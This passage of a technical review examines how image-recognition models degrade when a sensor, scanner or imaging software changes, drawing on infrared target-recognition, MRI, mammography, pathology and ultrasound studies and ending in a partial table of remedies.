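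The classifier trained with full labels reached nearly 94% accuracy on the long-wave images, so the images contained enough detail for that level of accuracy. The gap of almost 14 points must therefore come mainly from the missing labels and imperfect translation. This gap does not measure how much accuracy the original mid-wave classifier would have lost on long-wave images without any adaptation, which is what an operator would want to know after a sudden camera replacement.

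The numbers are also very uncertain. The long-wave percentages are consistent with a test set of 95 pictures, of which the adapted classifier would have got 76 right and the older method 75. With so few pictures, chance alone makes a score of 80% uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FDCT*, trained a larger classifier on the same collection, and it scored 84.29% on mid-wave images and 91.43% on long-wave ones. The mid-wave score was almost 12 points lower than in the earlier study, which had found mid-wave easier than long-wave. A difference of a few points on this collection therefore means little, and the results give no good reason to prefer either band for recognition.

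### What a score of 99.6% says about a new camera

Far more research uses a database distributed by the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a US defence organisation. According to DSIAC, the US Army's night-vision laboratory recorded the images to support work on automatic target recognition. The database contains 189 mid-wave and 97 visible video sequences of 1,800 frames each. The targets include ten types of military and civilian vehicle in a desert, at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres in steps of 500 metres. Each vehicle drove in a circle so that the camera recorded it from all sides, once by day and once by night at each distance.

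In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) adapted the YOLOv5 detector to this database. They list one mid-wave camera, "cegr", and one visible camera, "ilco". They trained the detector on mid-wave images of four vehicle types at distances from 1 to 2.5 kilometres. It reached a mean average precision of 99.6% on other frames from the same distances and 37.7% on frames from 3 kilometres. The unmodified YOLOv5 scored 99.4% and 26.3% on the same tests.

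The 99.6% is partly a result of how similar neighbouring video frames are. There is one day and one night video for each vehicle and distance, so test frames from the same distances almost certainly come from the same videos as training frames. Consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and a vehicle at the stated 10 miles per hour moves about 15 centimetres in that time. If the frames were divided at random, the detector was trained on nearly identical pictures of the same vehicle against the same ground.

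Moving from 2.5 to 3 kilometres reduces the area of a vehicle in the image by about 30%, but a lack of detail is unlikely to explain the detector's collapse. A mid-wave classifier that Sami and colleagues trained on all distances in the same database in 2024 correctly identified 99.45% of targets at 3 kilometres and 93.55% at 5. Its task was easier because it received images already cropped around the target and rescaled to a common distance, and it probably also benefited from near-identical training frames. Even so, the images from 3 kilometres must have held enough information to tell the vehicles apart, so the detector seems largely to have failed to cope with smaller targets and different surroundings.

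The database also supports tests across sensing modalities. Sami and colleagues transferred labels from its mid-wave images to its visible ones. They reached 76.61% accuracy without visible labels, 88.49% with labels for 1% of the visible images and 97.13% with labels for 10%. With all the visible images labelled, accuracy was 99.28%. Even 1% of a one-minute video is 18 frames, which can show the vehicle from many sides. Özertem (2024), in *Analyzing DSIAC ATR algorithm development database utilizing transfer learning*, also studied changes of distance, wavelength and time of day. None of these tests involves a change from one mid-wave camera to another.

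One mid-wave camera recorded all the images, so every training and test frame reflects that camera's optics, gain differences and processing. A detector could depend heavily on any of these and still score 99.6%. The score therefore does not show how much worse the detector might do with a different mid-wave camera.

The result at 3 kilometres is more informative for a buyer. If each pixel of a new camera covers a 20% wider strip of the scene, a vehicle at 2.5 kilometres looks as small as it did at 3 kilometres with the old camera. The surroundings and the air would be closer to those in the training data than they were in the test by Safdar and colleagues, so the score might well fall by less than 62 points. But even with less noise and a fresh correction, this modest change in pixel coverage could take the detector outside the conditions in which it scored 99.6%.

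## What do differences between scanner makers show in medical imaging?

Hospitals provide much more public evidence about device changes than armed forces do. Several makers sell machines that image the same organs, and DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has fields for the machine's maker and model. Biopsies, laboratory tests or later visits often confirm the diagnosis, so researchers can check a recognition model's output against more than another person's reading of the same image.

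Some of these machines are more like ordinary cameras than others. A slide scanner is a visible-light camera on a microscope, and a retinal camera photographs the back of the eye, so both have the lens, detector and processing discussed so far. An X-ray machine has a detector and processing but no lens. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) builds pictures from radio signals, and the operator's settings affect how bright each tissue looks. MRI is therefore useful for learning how models react to an unfamiliar device, but much less useful for learning which camera differences matter.

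The comparisons also differ in how well they isolate the scanner's effect. In the strongest design, researchers scan the same specimen on each device, so the tissue, its staining and its diagnosis stay the same. A weaker design compares patients scanned on different machines at one hospital. The patient groups may differ, but procedures and labels are probably similar. Comparisons between hospitals are weakest, because patients, procedures, staining and labels can all differ along with the scanner.

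### Recognising the maker and relying on it

Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, trained three networks to tell whether a brain scan came from a GE, Philips or Siemens machine. Average accuracy was above 98% on ADNI1 and ADNI2, two sets of scans from Alzheimer's research, and on CALSNIC2, a Canadian collection on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). It was between 93% and 96% on PPMI, a collection on Parkinson's disease from 21 centres. The CALSNIC2 result is less impressive than it looks, since always answering "Siemens" would be right for 75% of its scans.

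Models can clearly learn to identify a scanner's maker easily, but the differences between makers' images come from scan settings as well as hardware. In CALSNIC2, for example, the flip angle, which affects the contrast between tissues, was 16 degrees on GE machines and 10 on the others.

These results do not show that a diagnostic model relies on the scanner maker's mark. As with cameras and vehicle types, recognising the maker helps a network only if the disease is more common in one maker's training scans. Even without such an imbalance, a change of maker can make the model less accurate, because different settings or processing may alter the tissue detail the diagnosis depends on.

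Kushol and colleagues tested this possibility by training disease classifiers on one maker's scans and testing them on the other two makers' scans. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ADDFormer, usually the best of their networks. In each cell, the first number is for unseen scans from the training maker and the second is for scans from the other makers. Mild cognitive impairment is a stage between normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease.

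| Patients compared with healthy people | Trained on GE | Trained on Siemens | Trained on Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI1 | 86 → 86 | 88 → 79 | 85 → 71 |
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI2 | 89 → 80 | 86 → 83 | 91 → 75 |
| Mild cognitive impairment, ADNI1 | 75 → 71 | 71 → 66 | 71 → 64 |
| Parkinson's disease, PPMI | 88 → 63 | 72 → 60 | 82 → 67 |
| ALS, CALSNIC2 | 82 → 61 | 78 → 68 | 79 → 62 |

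Accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and the average drop across all 15 was 11 points. The exception was the GE-trained classifier for Alzheimer's disease on ADNI1, which was equally accurate on the other makers' scans.

Some of the larger losses may have other causes. In the first row, 62% of the Philips scans came from healthy people, compared with half of the GE and Siemens scans. A network that learned from the Philips scans to favour the answer "healthy" would lose accuracy on the others even if all three makers' images looked the same.

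The Parkinson's results are the least trustworthy. PPMI had few GE or Philips scans of healthy people, so Kushol and colleagues added some from ADNI2. The ADNI2 volunteers averaged about 75 years old, and the Parkinson's patients about 62. A network could therefore tell patients from healthy people partly by age, or by traces of the study that made the scans. These shortcuts would mostly fail on the Siemens scans, which included few ADNI2 volunteers, and they may explain much of the GE-trained network's 25-point loss. The ALS results are limited by a small sample, since CALSNIC2 has only 49 GE scans and each test of a GE-trained network on GE scans used about seven.

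### Different patients, at one hospital or several

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, ran a similar test on seven public datasets. They divided each dataset by scanner maker, trained a network on each part and tested it on both. Testing on the other maker's scans lowered the AUC by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for computed tomography (CT). Guo and colleagues suggest that the drop was smallest for CT because its acquisition is more standardised.

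The MRI average depends heavily on a single result. A network trained to find prostate tumours on Siemens scans dropped from 0.791 to 0.505, which is no better than chance. Without this result, the average loss for MRI is 0.034, close to the loss for CT. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres. In the five datasets that each came from a single institution, the average loss was 0.031. This fits the suspicion that differences between hospitals inflate the apparent effect of the scanner, but one bad result is not enough to confirm it.

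Three comparisons showed no loss. Two were for CT scans of throat cancer. In the third, a network trained on Siemens MRI scans of breast cancer scored 0.791 on Siemens scans and 0.796 on GE scans. But a network trained on GE scans scored 0.836 on the same GE scans. The GE patients may have been easier to classify, which would have hidden a loss of about 0.04 from training on Siemens scans. The scores varied by more than this between training runs, so it is uncertain whether there was a loss. When the patients differ, it helps to compare two networks on the same patients as well as one network on two sets of patients.

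The losses were much larger in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025), a study of mammograms from the British breast screening programme. The researchers trained one network on Hologic images, one on GE images and one on an equal mixture of Hologic, GE and Siemens images, with 2,169 women in each training set. The networks had to identify women whose breast density, the share of dense tissue in the breast, was in the top quarter.

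The Hologic-trained network had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. The GE-trained network scored 0.97 on GE images but 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two makers. Chance variation in training cannot explain these gaps, because five more networks trained on separate sets of Hologic images all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on the Hologic test.

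Differences between the women are also unlikely to explain the failure on GE images. The Hologic and GE groups had almost the same average age, and their average breast densities were 7.7% and 7.2%. The women with Siemens images were older and had denser breasts, so the effect of patient differences is harder to rule out in that comparison.

The labels are a weaker point, because a commercial program, Volpara, calculated them from the mammograms and no later outcome confirmed them. If Volpara's estimates were somewhat too high for one maker, more of that maker's images would count as dense. But this wouldn't scramble the order of the women within the GE group, which is what the AUC measures. The GE-trained network's score of 0.97 also shows that the GE images contained the information the task required. The Hologic-trained network must have failed mainly because the GE images differed from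 the images it was trained on.

Hickman and colleagues could not tell whether the detectors or the processing made the images look different. Hologic and Siemens use selenium detectors with pixels 70 micrometres wide, and GE uses caesium iodide with 100-micrometre pixels. The similar detectors could explain the better transfer from Hologic to Siemens, but processing is just as plausible, since a software update alone affected a deployed mammography model. Unprocessed images would help to separate the two explanations, but the screening programme doesn't routinely keep them. Dense tissue appears largely as brightness, which processing changes directly, so a model that detects tumours might lose less accuracy than these density classifiers.

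An earlier study of retinal cameras found smaller losses. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease on images from one camera brand in EyePACS, a large public collection. They measured agreement with the recorded grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which allows for chance agreement and penalises large errors more than small ones. Kappa was 0.877 for the training brand and between 0.737 and 0.811 for four other brands. Yang and colleagues suggest that differences in sharpness and colour caused the losses, for instance by making dust look like a small haemorrhage. Other causes are possible because the images from each brand show different patients, and kappa depends on how common each grade is. Yang and colleagues also had to infer the brands, which the collection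 did not record.

### The same tissue on two scanners

Pathologists diagnose many diseases from thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides. The same slide can go through several scanners, so paired tests are easier here than in most other kinds of imaging. For *SCORPION* (2025), researchers scanned 48 slides on five devices and aligned the scans to obtain 480 regions, each imaged by all five scanners.

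Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, used an older collection in which an Aperio and a Hamamatsu scanner each imaged the same breast-cancer tissue. They trained networks on the Aperio images to judge how abnormal the cell nuclei were. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. A perfect model scores 1. The best colour network's F1 fell from 0.71 on Aperio images to 0.39 on Hamamatsu images for moderate abnormality, and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe abnormality.

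Different patients, staining or labels cannot explain these losses, but the test was small. It used 120 patches of tissue, only 22 of them severe, and the network got 3 of those 22 right on the Hamamatsu images. The network was already weak on the Aperio images, with an overall AUC of 0.67, which fell to 0.55 on the Hamamatsu images. The experiment is good evidence that changing scanners can make a poor model almost useless, but it does not reliably show how much a well-trained model would lose.

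Srisermphoak and colleagues also trained the same type of network on six kinds of grayscale image. On the second scanner, these networks lost 0.06 to 0.09 in AUC, compared with 0.12 for the colour version. Colour therefore seems to account for some of the loss, and the rest must come from differences that remain in grayscale, such as sharpness or contrast. With so few patches, though, a difference of a few hundredths is uncertain.

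*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested a standard method for finding dividing cells, using 200 breast-cancer cases and four scanners. The average F1 score fell from 0.683 when models were trained on images from the test scanner to 0.325 when they were trained on images from one other scanner. Aubreville attributes this loss to the choice of scanner alone.

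In *Mind the Gap* (2022), training a tumour-marking network on several scanners reduced but did not eliminate the differences in performance between them. All the models did worst on the same scanner. Its images were probably less suitable for the task, since they were in every training set and so could not have been unfamiliar. Replacing a good scanner with one like this could lower accuracy even after retraining.

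### Have large pretrained models narrowed the gap?

Pathology foundation models are large networks that learn general features from huge numbers of tissue images, usually without labels. Researchers then train a small classifier on these features for each diagnosis. The evidence suggests that the best of these models have narrowed the performance gap between scanners, but some others have not, and none has reliably removed it.

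*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with an older network. The researchers chose eight cases for each of 14 diagnoses, covering soft-tissue cancers (sarcomas) and diseases that resemble them. At least three specialists had reviewed each case, and molecular tests and other evidence supported the diagnosis. One hospital stained all the slides, and the researchers scanned each on Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3D-Histech devices. They trained a separate classifier on each scanner's images and tested all three on the same 280 Aperio slides. The training scanner changes and the test scanner stays the same, which reverses the usual order but measures the same mismatch.

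The foundation models TITAN and UNI-v2 remained highly accurate whichever scanner supplied the training images. Three others, CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM, were noticeably less accurate when the training images came from Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech scanners, as was the older network ResNet50. The abstract nevertheless lists Virchow among the models that were robust to staining and scanning, so a buyer would do better to look at results for the specific model and the specific change.

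The study also shows why scanner differences in a model's features need not harm diagnosis. Chai and colleagues plotted UNI-v2's features for tissue that three scanners had imaged. The features formed groups by diagnosis, and within each diagnosis they formed three smaller groups that matched the scanners. Classifiers built on these features still performed well when the scanner changed. TITAN's features showed little separation by scanner.

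In another test, Chai and colleagues used slides from 74 institutions, all scanned on Aperio scanners. Average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses fell from 93% to 87% for TITAN, from 94% to 84% for UNI-v2 and from 82% to 47% for ResNet50. Since the scanners were the same, these losses must come from staining, the choice of cases or other differences between the institutions. If each institution had used a different scanner, a researcher could easily have blamed the scanners.

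*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) found that changing scanners had very little effect on how models graded cancer in prostate biopsies. Researchers scanned the same slides on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium devices and compared the grades each model gave. Average kappa between scanners was 0.956 for a model built for the task, 0.929 for the foundation model Virchow2 and 0.905 for UNI, another foundation model, so the foundation models had no advantage here. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most disagreements were by one grade. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because a model that made the same mistakes on all three scanners would still show perfect agreement.

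Changing the scanner can affect a model's scores even when its rankings stay stable. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared models on identical slides from different devices. According to the summary in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), AUC remained largely stable, but calibration, the match between a model's scores and the actual frequency of disease, shifted with the scanner. A fixed operating threshold may then miss tumours that the model still ranks above healthy tissue, and an acceptance test based only on AUC would not reveal this. Neither a model's size nor the amount of its training data reliably predicted its robustness.

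The features themselves still differ between scanners. In the contrastive fine-tuning study, each model was given a patch of tissue from one scanner and had to find the same spot among 256 patches from another. Seven foundation models chose correctly 75% to 98% of the time. When the stain differed instead of the scanner, they chose correctly 56% to 83% of the time. This was harder partly because the differently stained patches came from neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

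Further training on matched scans raised all seven models' results across scanners to more than 99%, on combinations of scanner and stain that this training had not included. The test used the same tissue locations as the training, so it does not show how well the method works on new tissue. Calibration became worse for four of the seven models, which made their scores less trustworthy even though they had become better at matching images across scanners.

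The remaining difference can be hard to remove even when it looks simple. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a scanner's effect on the features of one model, H-Optimus-0, as a nearly linear offset, but reports that correcting such shifts requires deep changes to the model. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) left two models unchanged and learned a correction from paired scans, which reduced the average distance between the features of matching images by only 16.3% to 38.5%. The two studies used different measures and perhaps different models, and neither result shows how many diagnoses would change.

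Large benchmarks point in the same direction but don't isolate the scanner. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), the journal version of a preprint by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), reports weaknesses in all 20 foundation models tested. Its robustness index looks at the images whose features are most similar to those of a given image. It counts those that show the same kind of tissue from another medical centre ($SO$) and those that show a different kind from the same centre ($OS$):

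$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

An index of 1 means that tissue similarity always outweighs centre similarity in these counts. A low value could be due to differences in staining as easily as differences between scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), a narrower benchmark, used lung-cancer specimens imaged on several scanners and found that predictions of a gene mutation still varied with the scanner.

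The question is still open for MRI. Guo and colleagues and Kushol and colleagues mostly tested conventional networks, and neither study included a large model pretrained on medical scans. The progress in pathology may not carry over to MRI, because changing MRI settings can alter the relative brightness of tissues much more than changing slide scanners does.

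## What happens to a deployed model when its sensor is upgraded?

When a device is upgraded, the recognition model has already worked with the old equipment, someone has set its operating threshold for that equipment, and users expect the new images to be at least as good. The best documented case comes from breast screening in Scotland.

### A software update in Scottish breast screening

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested Mia, a commercial cancer-detection system, on mammograms from 55,916 screening visits in the NHS Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia analysed the images years later and did not affect anyone's care, so the study simulates what a deployed model would have done.

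Mia gives the four images from each visit a single score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the operating threshold, Mia flags the woman for recall, which means calling her back for further tests. Five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines took all the images. All five ran software version 1.7 at the start, and the researchers knew of no differences between them.

The first problem, unrelated to any update, was that Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at its preset threshold of 0.1117, whereas the screening service recalled 5.0%. Mia did rank the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. Its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had calibrated it on several machines, including an older Hologic model, but had not evaluated it on the one used here.

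Kheiron then used a sample of 16,204 screens to set the site's threshold at 0.2938. The researchers plotted Mia's monthly recall rate at this threshold and found that it jumped on four of the five machines, each at a different date. Mia stayed the same throughout, but the image headers showed that the jumps coincided with an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Monthly recall rate | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
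|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The human readers did no worse on the new images. The first reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, rose from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose from 95.1% to 95.6%. The gain in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. The update roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, but radiologists who checked the new images by eye would have had no reason to reject it.

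### Why the software is the likely cause

Mia's recall rate could also have risen because different women attended or because staff changed how they took the images, but such changes would normally affect all the machines at about the same time. The software updates came at different times. The researchers estimate that machine 4 changed in September 2016, machine 1 in February 2019, machine 2 in March and machine 3 in May. Machine 5, a mobile unit, kept the old software.

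For about 29 months, machine 4 ran the new software while the other four ran the old. The ranges of monthly recall rates for the two versions do not overlap. Any other cause would have to have affected one machine in 2016 and three others at separate times in 2019, coinciding with the update each time. More cancer among the women cannot explain the rise in recalls either, because screening found 8.4 cancers per 1,000 visits with the old software (384 in 45,660) and 6.4 with the new (66 in 10,256).

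The study can't separate the effect of the software update from that of other changes, because an engineer who installs the software may also recalibrate the detector or adjust other settings on the same visit. The comparison is also unpaired: different women attended before and after the update, and nobody processed the same raw data with both versions. The study covers only one AI product and four updates at one centre. Most of the evidence from the main three-year period comes from machine 4, since machines 1 and 2 were updated only in its last two months and machine 3 after it had ended.

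It is also unclear what the update did to the images. De Vries and colleagues say only that it included several enhancements that may have affected them. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, write that the update changed the sharpness in a way people could hardly see. But they report a fourfold rise in recalls rather than a threefold one, and a different software version, 1.10.0.412. De Vries and colleagues took their version number from the image headers, so it is probably the more reliable one.

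A change in image sharpness could plausibly affect a deployed model's performance after an upgrade. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a simulated update to a scanner's processing that made the images sharper. After this update, the balance between the model's sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly and substantially.

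### How a shift in scores moves the operating point

A small worked example shows how a model can produce far more false alarms without becoming worse at ranking. Suppose that its scores for images without a target follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for images with a target have mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation, and the operating threshold is 1.645. If a new sensor adds $\delta$ to every score, the two rates become

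$$\text{false alarms} = 1-\Phi(1.645-\delta), \qquad \text{detections} = 1-\Phi(1.645-2.5-\delta)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The last row of the table adds a different kind of change, in which only the scores of real targets fall.

| Effect of the new sensor | False alarms | Detections | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 80% | 0.96 |
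| Every score rises by 0.5 | 12.6% | 91% | 0.96 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 1.6% | 64% | 0.96 |
| Only target scores fall by 0.5 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |

When all the scores shift by 0.5, the AUC stays the same, and shifting the threshold by the same amount restores the original rates exactly. When only the target scores fall, no threshold restores both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold to 1.145 brings detections back to 80% but raises false alarms to 12.6%.

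A fall in scores is harder to notice than a rise, because the operator sees fewer alarms and may well conclude that the new sensor is an improvement. In 1,000 images, 10 of which contain a target, a fall of 0.5 reduces false alarms from about 50 to 16 but increases missed targets from 2 to nearly 4.

The Scottish scores shifted in the opposite direction. Mia's recall rate rose from about 11% to 31%, based on the midpoints of the monthly ranges. If the healthy women's scores are roughly normally distributed on some scale, this corresponds to an upward shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the shift in the example.

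Kheiron responded by setting separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. It chose each threshold to make sensitivity and specificity as close to equal as possible on a calibration set. The images from the new software included so few cancers that the researchers had to supply 35 more from machine 4.

On the 45,444 visits outside the calibration data, the two new thresholds lowered Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. That would have meant about 16,000 fewer recalls, but Mia found 277 of the 303 cancers instead of 298. The first human reader found 261 and recalled 5.4% of the women. The 13.0% already includes the higher threshold for the new software, although *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the recall rate as falling to 13.0% and then tripling after the update.

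It is unclear whether the new thresholds fully undid the effect of the update. The study does not report a separate AUC for each software version, and the overall AUC of 0.95 combines the two. On machine 4, which ran the new software for most of the period, Mia's specificity was 87.3%, in line with the other machines, but it found only 26 of 31 cancers (84%), compared with more than 90% on each of the others. With only 31 cancers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 66% to 95%, so the result is consistent with both a complete recovery and a serious loss.

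The size of the shift also depends on the model. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for three AI systems on one maker's mammograms and applied them to another maker's. This resembles replacing the whole machine. With thresholds from GE images, false positives on Philips images rose by 63% for one system and by more than 430% for the other two. With thresholds from Philips images, false positives on GE images fell by 39% to 78%, but the systems also found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. The same system was the least affected in both directions.

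These figures reflect more than a shift in scores. All three systems were better at ranking Philips images than GE images, and the two sets of images came from different women. Schurz and colleagues argue that differences between the women were not the main reason for the results, because age, breast density and the ratio of cancers to healthy cases were similar across the sites.

### An ultrasound update that changed the ranking

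New imaging software can also change how well a model distinguishes disease from health. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied an ultrasound technique that estimates the stiffness of a breast mass from how fast a shear wave travels through it. They trained their models on 1,288 cases measured with the original software, then tested them on 385 other cases that a physician had measured with both the original and the updated software, so the patients and diagnoses were the same in each comparison.

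| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two models performed better on data from updated software, without being retrained on data from it. The updated software records a wider range of wave speeds and displays very stiff masses better, much as a camera with more dynamic range separates bright surfaces that an older one would clip. The average wave speed measured in the same masses rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second, compared with an average of 4.02 in the training cases.

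Differences in how the models treat unusually high speeds might explain why MARS got worse. A logistic regression that has learned that stiffness is a sign of cancer keeps raising the score as stiffness increases, even beyond the values it was trained on. A more flexible model can lower the score beyond those values and rank the stiffest masses too low. Cai and colleagues also point to the models' structure, but they did not test this explanation. The evidence that MARS got worse is also fairly weak (p = 0.045).

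The improvement depended on the probability of cancer at which doctors would act. Cai and colleagues calculated each model's net benefit, which weighs cancers found against unnecessary treatment. For logistic regression, the updated software was better only at probabilities between 0.19 and 0.61 or between 0.67 and 0.89, so a clinic that acts at 0.10 would apparently have gained nothing.

These models used a few measured values, chiefly age and wave speed, rather than the images themselves. An update can affect a network that reads pixels in many more ways, so the gains may not carry over. Still, the study shows that new software does not always harm old models. An upgrade can improve or worsen a model's ranking of cases, and either way it can also shift the operating point.

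### How often the equipment changes

Updates like the Scottish one are routine. Mackenzie and colleagues collected image headers from 498 British mammography machines of seven models and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model. They also followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024. Between two and six versions were in use at any time, and one version stayed in use for ten years while others were used for only one or two.

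Past updates have altered exposure control, contrast, the correction for uneven detector response and the appearance of the skin edge. Some of these changes affect the recorded X-ray signal as well as its processing. Manufacturers' release notes sometimes omit changes, and hospitals sometimes cannot reverse a bad update. The audit counted settings without running any AI, so it shows how often a model's input might change but does not measure how often accuracy changes as a result.

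One precaution is to pause updates to the imaging equipment. In 2023, the Scottish site tried a newer version of Mia in live screening, as de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Because of the earlier finding, the site paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines for the study's duration of about seven months. Kheiron had recommended recalibration before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the researchers reused thresholds from the site's older data.

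At one of these thresholds, Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the increase may have come from ordinary variation or a change in the machines' software before the study began. The newer version of Mia could also explain it. The cause remains uncertain, even though the site knew about the problem and froze its equipment.

### Replacing the thermal camera on a vehicle or aircraft

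The Scottish machines got new software but, as far as anyone knows, kept their detectors. When a military platform gets a new thermal camera, the detector, lens and processing usually change together. This changes the noise, pixel pitch (the spacing between pixels), blur, non-uniformity correction and automatic gain control, and the recognition model may be the only part that stays the same.

With the same lens and at the same distance, an object covers more pixels on a sensor whose pixels are closer together. For example, the old camera might have 640 × 512 pixels spaced 17 micrometres apart and the new one 1,280 × 1,024 pixels spaced 12 micrometres apart, both with a 50-millimetre lens. At a distance of 1 kilometre, each pixel covers 34 centimetres with the old camera and 24 centimetres with the new one. A vehicle 6 metres long and 2.4 metres high therefore grows from about 18 × 7 pixels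 to 25 × 10.

But if the model accepts only 640 × 512 images, the software may halve the width and height of every frame. The vehicle then shrinks to about 13 × 5 pixels, half the area it had with the old camera, because the smaller frame spreads the same number of pixels over a wider field of view. A vehicle at 1 kilometre now looks as small as one at 1.4 kilometres did before. This reduction in size is larger than the one at which the performance of the detector tested by Safdar and colleagues collapsed.

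Cutting each frame into four full-size tiles avoids the shrinking, but it takes about four times as much computing, and vehicles are then 1.4 times as long and high in pixels as in the model's training images. Their edges are also less sharp from one pixel to the next. With a perfect f/1.2 lens and radiation of 10 micrometres, the old camera preserves about 36% of the contrast in the finest detail its pixels can represent, while the new one preserves about 25% in its own, finer detail. Although a person sees more detail in the new image, the steps between neighbouring pixels are weaker for a network that responds to them.

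Lower noise can also cause errors. It may reveal warm stones, patches of vegetation and other clutter that the old camera's noise had hidden. A human observer quickly learns to ignore these objects, but a model that was not trained on them may report some as targets.

All these effects can raise scores for some targets and lower them for others. In the earlier example, suppose the new camera raises the scores of nearby vehicles by 0.5, lowers those of distant vehicles by 0.5 and leaves the background unchanged. The detection rate would rise to 91% for the near group and fall to 64% for the far one. If the groups are equally large, the average would be 78%, only two points below the original 80%. The average would hide a serious loss at long range, and no single new threshold would suit both groups.

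Soldiers who try the new camera can judge whether the picture is clearer, but they can't see the model's scores. Manufacturers also tune images for human viewers. Mackenzie and colleagues note that mammography processing may adapt the contrast to the response of the human eye, and that this probably loses some information. A thermal camera could lose information in a similar way if its maker designed the gain control for a display.

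Lens instead chooses the exposure to suit the model. Baek and colleagues describe the method as independent of the camera because it needs only a list of the available settings, but they expect its performance to vary with the hardware.

### Evidence from cars and military programmes

A search found no public report comparing the same model's performance before and after a military or automotive sensor upgrade. Armies and car makers may well have unpublished results of this kind.

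The closest automotive evidence comes from simulation. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) tested detectors that use a vehicle's cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. When detectors were moved to a different camera setup, their mean average precision was on average 19.6% lower than that of detectors trained for that setup. All the detectors also located objects less accurately after the move.

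The paper attributes the loss to overfitting to one camera setup, and the size of the loss varied with the detector's design. However, "setup" seems to include both the cameras and their positions on the vehicle. A detector that estimates distance depends heavily on camera position, so replacing a camera in the same mount might cause a smaller loss.

The US Army plans to replace an older system, LRAS3, with FALCONS, a long-range sensor for scouts and fire-support troops. This kind of upgrade needs a before-and-after test. According to DVIDS's *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*, a 2026 US military news report, FALCONS will combine a third-generation thermal camera with software that helps operators detect and recognise targets. Thirteen soldiers tried early designs in February 2026, but the trial dealt with ergonomics, button layout and the user interface. The report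 gives no recognition results for either system.

The Army is also adapting its target-recognition software for drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the centre has tested the software with an operational unit and is working with companies to put it on commercial drones and their payloads. It trains the models on images from a range of environments, which should help with unfamiliar scenery. The article doesn't give the number of different cameras that supplied those images, or any accuracy figures from before or after the move to drones.

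## What restores performance after a sensor change?

Remedies range from changing only how a system uses the model's scores, which takes the least work, to replacing the model, which takes the most. The table lists five in order of how much data they need from the new sensor.

| Remedy | What it needs from the new sensor | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Labelled images, or at least an alarm rate | A shift that moves all scores alike | Worse ranking of targets against background |
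| Aligned scores | A few hundred unlabelled cases in the usual mix | Any distortion that keeps the scores in order | Worse ranking, or a changed mix of cases |
| Converted images | Unlabelled images, ideally of scenes that the old sensor also recorded | Unfamiliar contrast, colour or texture | Errors that the conversion itself adds |
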